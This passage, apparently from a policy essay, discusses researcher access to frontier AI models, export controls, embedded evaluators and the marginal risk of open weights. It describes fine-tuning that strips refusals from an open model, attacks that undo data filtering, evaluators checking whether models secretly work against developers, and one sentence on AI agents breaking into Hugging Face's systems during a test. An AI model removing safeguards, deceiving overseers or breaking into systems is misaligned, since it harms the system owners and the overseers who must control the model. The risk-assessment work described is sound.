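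Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the finding down. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that they concerned defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, spoke to technical staff on the case and said the problem did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which left outside experts little of the government's case to examine.

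Stamos also organized an open letter, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, urging the administration to reverse the order. They argued that the order would slow the people who find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. As an example of what defenders stood to lose, Scientific American reports that Mozilla said its Firefox team had used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of the browser. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the order a "very blunt instrument". He expected it to discourage people from relying on American companies and feared that Chinese ones would take their place.

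The order could also discourage people from looking for flaws in the models. A researcher who reports a jailbreak normally expects the developer to fix it while everyone else keeps using the model. In this case, someone shared a jailbreak with the government, and every customer lost access. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on a model might now hesitate to report a serious flaw in it, and a developer might be less willing to let outsiders search for one. Outside reviewers also took a personal risk. Axios reports that Anthropic brought in a researcher to assess Amazon's concerns and that the administration called this researcher a "radical Democrat".

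A government with good evidence of a dangerous jailbreak can't always wait 90 days for a fix. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. Such a process would also help researchers, who could at least find out why they had lost access to a model and what would restore it.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5's status did not change (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which also covers "deemed" exports, meaning giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Sobhan's *US lifts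 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 available worldwide the next day.

Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A team that started measuring jailbreaks on June 10 and resumed in July would have to treat the two periods as tests of different products, even if the weights had not changed.

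Most projects can survive an interruption of less than three weeks, but nobody knew on June 12 how long this one would last. A team with a July deadline would have had to decide quickly whether to start again on another model. Sobhan adds that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic. Even if a company promises not to suspend a researcher, it still has to obey an export order.

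### A lockout that OpenAI called a mistake

Five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access to Trusted Access for Cyber in August, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them that "this was an issue on our end".

Five accounts and a company's explanation, all secondhand, are weak evidence of how reliable the program is. OpenAI's explanation may well be correct, but the researchers had reason to suspect a deliberate decision because OpenAI was tightening its security at the time. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Researchers who lose access can't tell whether the cause is a fault or a punishment until the company explains.

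Members can also lose access through their own lapses. OpenAI can withdraw a member's approval if they turn off the required security settings or no longer have a registered hardware key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The company's help page directs users to a notice that explains the problem and how to correct it. It would take OpenAI little effort to send similar notices promptly when the fault is its own, and research agreements could add any lost days to the end of the project.

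### Britain's official testers

AISI is in a much stronger position than a university laboratory. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and it has long-standing arrangements with the main developers. But these arrangements are voluntary. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

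Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organizations got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a member of Parliament that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. In the same period, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

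On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra suggests that the policy had exceptions, or that American authorities had already finished testing that model.

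The reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1 is less clear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that decision to the White House too. But Politico's report concerned the later models, and Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, says Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access to the most powerful models. AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan did not name every model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the first news of the reversal. The uncertainty lasted about six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

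The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited talks with the US government and the developers, some of them held at a gathering that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. A university department could hardly arrange such talks. Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

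### The promise to let evaluators inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On September 29, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside audits.

Evaluators had asked to be embedded in AI companies because tests of a finished model come too late to detect some failures. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding might "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their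 findings.

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

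Anthropic partly answered that objection with a second appointment. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and talking to others. The company had therefore begun to keep its pledge within about a month, but the access will be useful only to the extent that METR can publish what it finds.

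In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell evaluators about problems that the company's documents omit.

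On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and the assessors have published some of their terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
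| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); later, the company's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, which no customer can. But their access is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;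 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He observes that the company presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. His conclusion about the commitment is fair on the published terms, because OpenAI has done only part of what Altman promised.

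Neither company has named a university as an embedded evaluator, and most of the announced work concerns whether a model misbehaves on its own. The assessors' tests of monitoring and safeguards overlap with language model security, but no one on OpenAI's list is assigned mainly to study how outsiders jailbreak its products or hide instructions in documents. Academics who study those attacks will mostly have to learn from what the assessors publish.

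Apollo negotiated useful terms for publication. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". A university could ask a developer for the same right, including the right to tell readers when and why the developer ended the university's access early.

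## How much risk wider release adds

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back from researchers or attackers. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds to what attackers could already do without it. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, an older downloaded model or a jailbroken chatbot, releasing another open model adds little risk.

### Six steps for judging a release

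Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defenses that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
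6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

How much risk a wider release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A new open model may add a lot to what people can find on the web but almost nothing to what other open models offer. Comparing it with a closed model requires checking how well the closed model's safeguards work, since Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer.

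They checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was available on the internet. Such a study may be correct without showing that open models add to the danger.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no way to weigh risks against benefits. It also covers only risks that someone has already identified.

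### Finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues examined the case of attackers who use a model to search software for flaws. Developers now cite this misuse more than any other when they restrict a model, although it targets other people's software rather than the model itself.

The possible attackers range from lone hackers to governments, and they already had plenty of tools in early 2024. Fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input until something breaks, are decades old, and the free toolkit Metasploit automates parts of an attack. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

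Defenders can run the same tools before attackers do and fix the flaws they find. Many companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so one flaw doesn't expose everything.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search for flaws in code with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. A closed model would not necessarily have stopped the criminals either. Its developer can monitor requests, but a request to find flaws in code may well be legitimate.

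The new risk also looked fairly easy to defend against. Defenders could use models to extend their fuzzers and watch for signs of an attack, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about open image models, which people had already used to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

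The conclusion about software flaws relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Claude Mythos Preview makes the last assumption look doubtful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber tests, most of them on building exploits (working attacks that take advantage of a known flaw). It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

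The 2024 conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a model as strong as Mythos, but the six steps still do. Restricting access to such a model also helps keep the first assumption true, because defenders with access get better tools than attackers.

### What tests of open models have measured

OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to measure the risk of a release in advance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model before its release to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

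The team easily trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, and it performed about as well as before on general tests. Making it more capable was harder. To improve it at biology, the team trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist data. It then beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

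For computer security, the team trained the model on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on harder exercises rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time or using tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably would not.

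The comparison with other open models was closer. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On one new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored higher by more than chance would explain. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other choices, such as a small training set and fairly simple tools, could have made it look safer. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on those tests and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

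Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in using marginal risk as a standard. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, and each developer truthfully calls the increase small. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, though nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of danger too.

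By July 2026 open models were far more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind the institute's estimate of the open-weight lag. One of the simulated networks represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it roughly matched. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

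These simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and a determined attacker might. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at building exploits, and it did not refuse to help with offensive work.

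Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because they lose control of a model once they publish it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Z.ai has an interest in rules that permit open releases, which makes its support for stricter limits somewhat more credible. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. The $46 run suggests that this barrier is lower for people who rent a hosted copy, though the hosting company could monitor them.

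### Does restricting a model delay attackers?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks a ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*. Writing in The Guardian about the suspension of Fable 5, he argued that people should assume other leading models are at most a few months behind it and open ones less than a year.

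The security company Vidoc tried to show that the delay had already ended. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. Both models identified the flaws in FreeBSD and Botan in all three attempts. Claude also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, though both came close. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

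Vidoc Security sells a product that finds and fixes software flaws, and its post ends by recommending that product. The company stands to gain if customers believe that access to Mythos matters less than the tools around a model. However, it disclosed that its test used only flaws that Anthropic had published and the software's maintainers had already repaired, and that it did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full FreeBSD attack.

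Vidoc skipped much of the search by starting from files known to contain a flaw. Scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000 at Vidoc's upper price, and people would then have to sort real flaws from false alarms. The test is good evidence that restricting Mythos does not keep this ability from other companies' paying customers, but it is not evidence about open weights, because both models Vidoc used are closed.

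The security company AISLE, which does its own AI-assisted bug hunting, included open models in its tests. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models AISLE tested, some of them small, caught the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE had given them the relevant piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the study did not show that a cheap open model could find the same flaws in a large body of code. AISLE also did not ask the models to build working exploits, which it acknowledged might take a model like Mythos.

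Epoch AI separates these two abilities and finds that the evidence for them differs considerably. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. The article also objects that the public has little information for judging Anthropic's decision to restrict the model and doesn't know how often the model raised false alarms.

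The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

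Restricting Mythos therefore limits exploit building more than the search for flaws. This is fairly good for defenders, because attackers need an exploit to break in, while maintainers can often repair a flaw without one. Maintainers do lose some help, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

Schneier may be right about the length of the delay but underrate its value. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a company knows of 600 serious flaws and can repair 100 a month. With a six-month head start, it can repair them all, but if attackers get an equally good tool after one month, 500 will still be unrepaired.

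The value of a head start depends on what people do with it. A repair protects only those who install it, and some old devices never get updates. Organizations outside the program benefit when its members repair widely used software, but they can't search their own code with the model. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that when OpenAI reserved the strongest features of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, it acknowledged that the limit would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

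If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for earlier models holds, an open model as capable as Mythos would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made, and Kimi K3's results on exploits suggest that open models may need longer.

### Benefits that are harder to count

Open weights also help defenders in principle. Tse and colleagues argue that a security team can adapt an open model and run it on its own machines during an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. A bank or hospital that can't send its code to another company may have no other way to use a strong model. Kapoor and colleagues add that customized open models may fail in more varied ways, so one weakness is less likely to affect every product at once.

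The benefits that matter most to security researchers are scientific: a fixed model for repeating experiments and access to its internals. AISI warns about the risks of open weights, but says its own Model Transparency team does some work that needs open weights. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarizes the same report as also finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

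| Claim | What people have measured | What they have only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Open models help attackers | Scores and costs in simulated attacks | How many more real attacks succeed |
| Users can remove safeguards | OpenAI cut refusals in its own open model to almost none | How many people do this in order to cause harm |
| Open weights help science | 258 papers in the CSET study needed the weights | How many flaws in widely used products companies repaired as a result |
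| Open models help defenders | Some recognize a known flaw in a short piece of code | Whether defenders repair more with them than with closed models |
| Restriction gives defenders time | The lag between open and closed models, and the flaws that partners found | How many attacks the delay prevented |

In every row, the measurements stop before the outcome people care about. The tests of risk are better designed, partly because developers and governments pay for them. A comparable test of the benefits would give two similar security teams the same code and budget, let only one use open models, and count the flaws each team repaired. The lack of such a test is no reason to assume that the benefits are small. We also can't conclude that the risk is small because there are no known attacks with open models, since developers can't see how a model is used when other people run it themselves.

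### Filtering the training data

A developer might publish weights with less risk if the model had never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and AISI tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

The full filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list and immediately passes the rest, which are more than 90 percent of the total. A small language model then classifies the flagged documents to determine which to remove. This second stage added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped it and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

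The filtered models scored much lower than the others on questions about biological threats and about the same on unrelated tests. The team then tried to add the missing material by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The effect of the filtering persisted, whereas fine-tuning had usually undone earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, within a few hundred steps.

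An attacker could fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Each of their fine-tuning attacks took two processors about 17 hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per processor. Good data is more expensive. The text they used came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

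The filter also can't stop a model from using information it is given. When the team gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a further protection that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and calls for tools to trace harmful models.

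Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI used about half as much biology-related training data for gpt-oss as for its closed o4-mini model, but Wallace and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. A model may need only a few good documents to learn a fact, so removing half of them could leave its knowledge intact. However, the two studies used very different models, and *Deep Ignorance* tested small ones with multiple-choice questions.

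Filtering training data is probably less useful against hacking than against biological threats. A model that writes software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software, and gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skills. Filtering also seems to work better on specific knowledge than on general behavior. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate.

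For security researchers, a filtered model is almost as useful as an ordinary one. They can study its internals, test prompt injections and attack its refusals. They can't use it to test how well refusal training keeps a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, because the filtered model lacks that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can compare them to see what removing the documents changed.

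### Delayed weights and older models

A company could also publish a model's weights some time after its commercial release. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public, which favors waiting when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a company publishes weights after 12 months and keeps the hosted snapshot running for 16, about as long as OpenAI plans to keep its main GPT-5 snapshots. Researchers would then have four months to check that the downloaded model behaves like the hosted one, and could repeat experiments on the downloaded model indefinitely.

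After 12 months, other open models would usually have caught up, so the release would add little risk. A fixed date is dangerous if the model was an unusual leap that nobody has matched. The company could instead wait until tests like OpenAI's show that existing open models are about as capable, even after an attacker's fine-tuning. It would still need an absolute limit on capability, or a series of companies could each roughly match the last release and gradually raise the level of what is openly available.

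Releasing retired models would help most with reproducing old papers. If OpenAI published the weights of Codex or GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers could repeat experiments that are now impossible. These models have modest abilities by current standards, so they would add little to the risk of hacking. Other risks don't decrease as a model ages. GPT-3.5 Turbo memorized parts of its training data, and if its weights were public, nobody could limit attempts to extract personal information from it. If a company's current products share training methods with the old model, researchers could use it as a surrogate to study those products, but attackers could also use it to prepare attacks on them.

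| Choice | What researchers get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed weights | Full access to a model that people used recently, too late to study it while it is new | The same model, after defenders have had time to prepare |
| Filtered training data | Full access at once, except for studies of the missing knowledge | A model they can alter freely but must supply with the missing material |
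| Older models | The exact models behind earlier papers, but little about new behavior | Modest abilities, memorized data and a possible surrogate for current products |

A company can decide to delay a release or publish an old model at any time, but it has to decide whether to filter the training data before training begins. Reversing that decision for a large model means paying to train it again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could make the choice less binding by training the model without the dangerous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and letting only trusted users connect the two. A developer could publish the weights of such a model and still control access to the database, although attackers could try to build their own.
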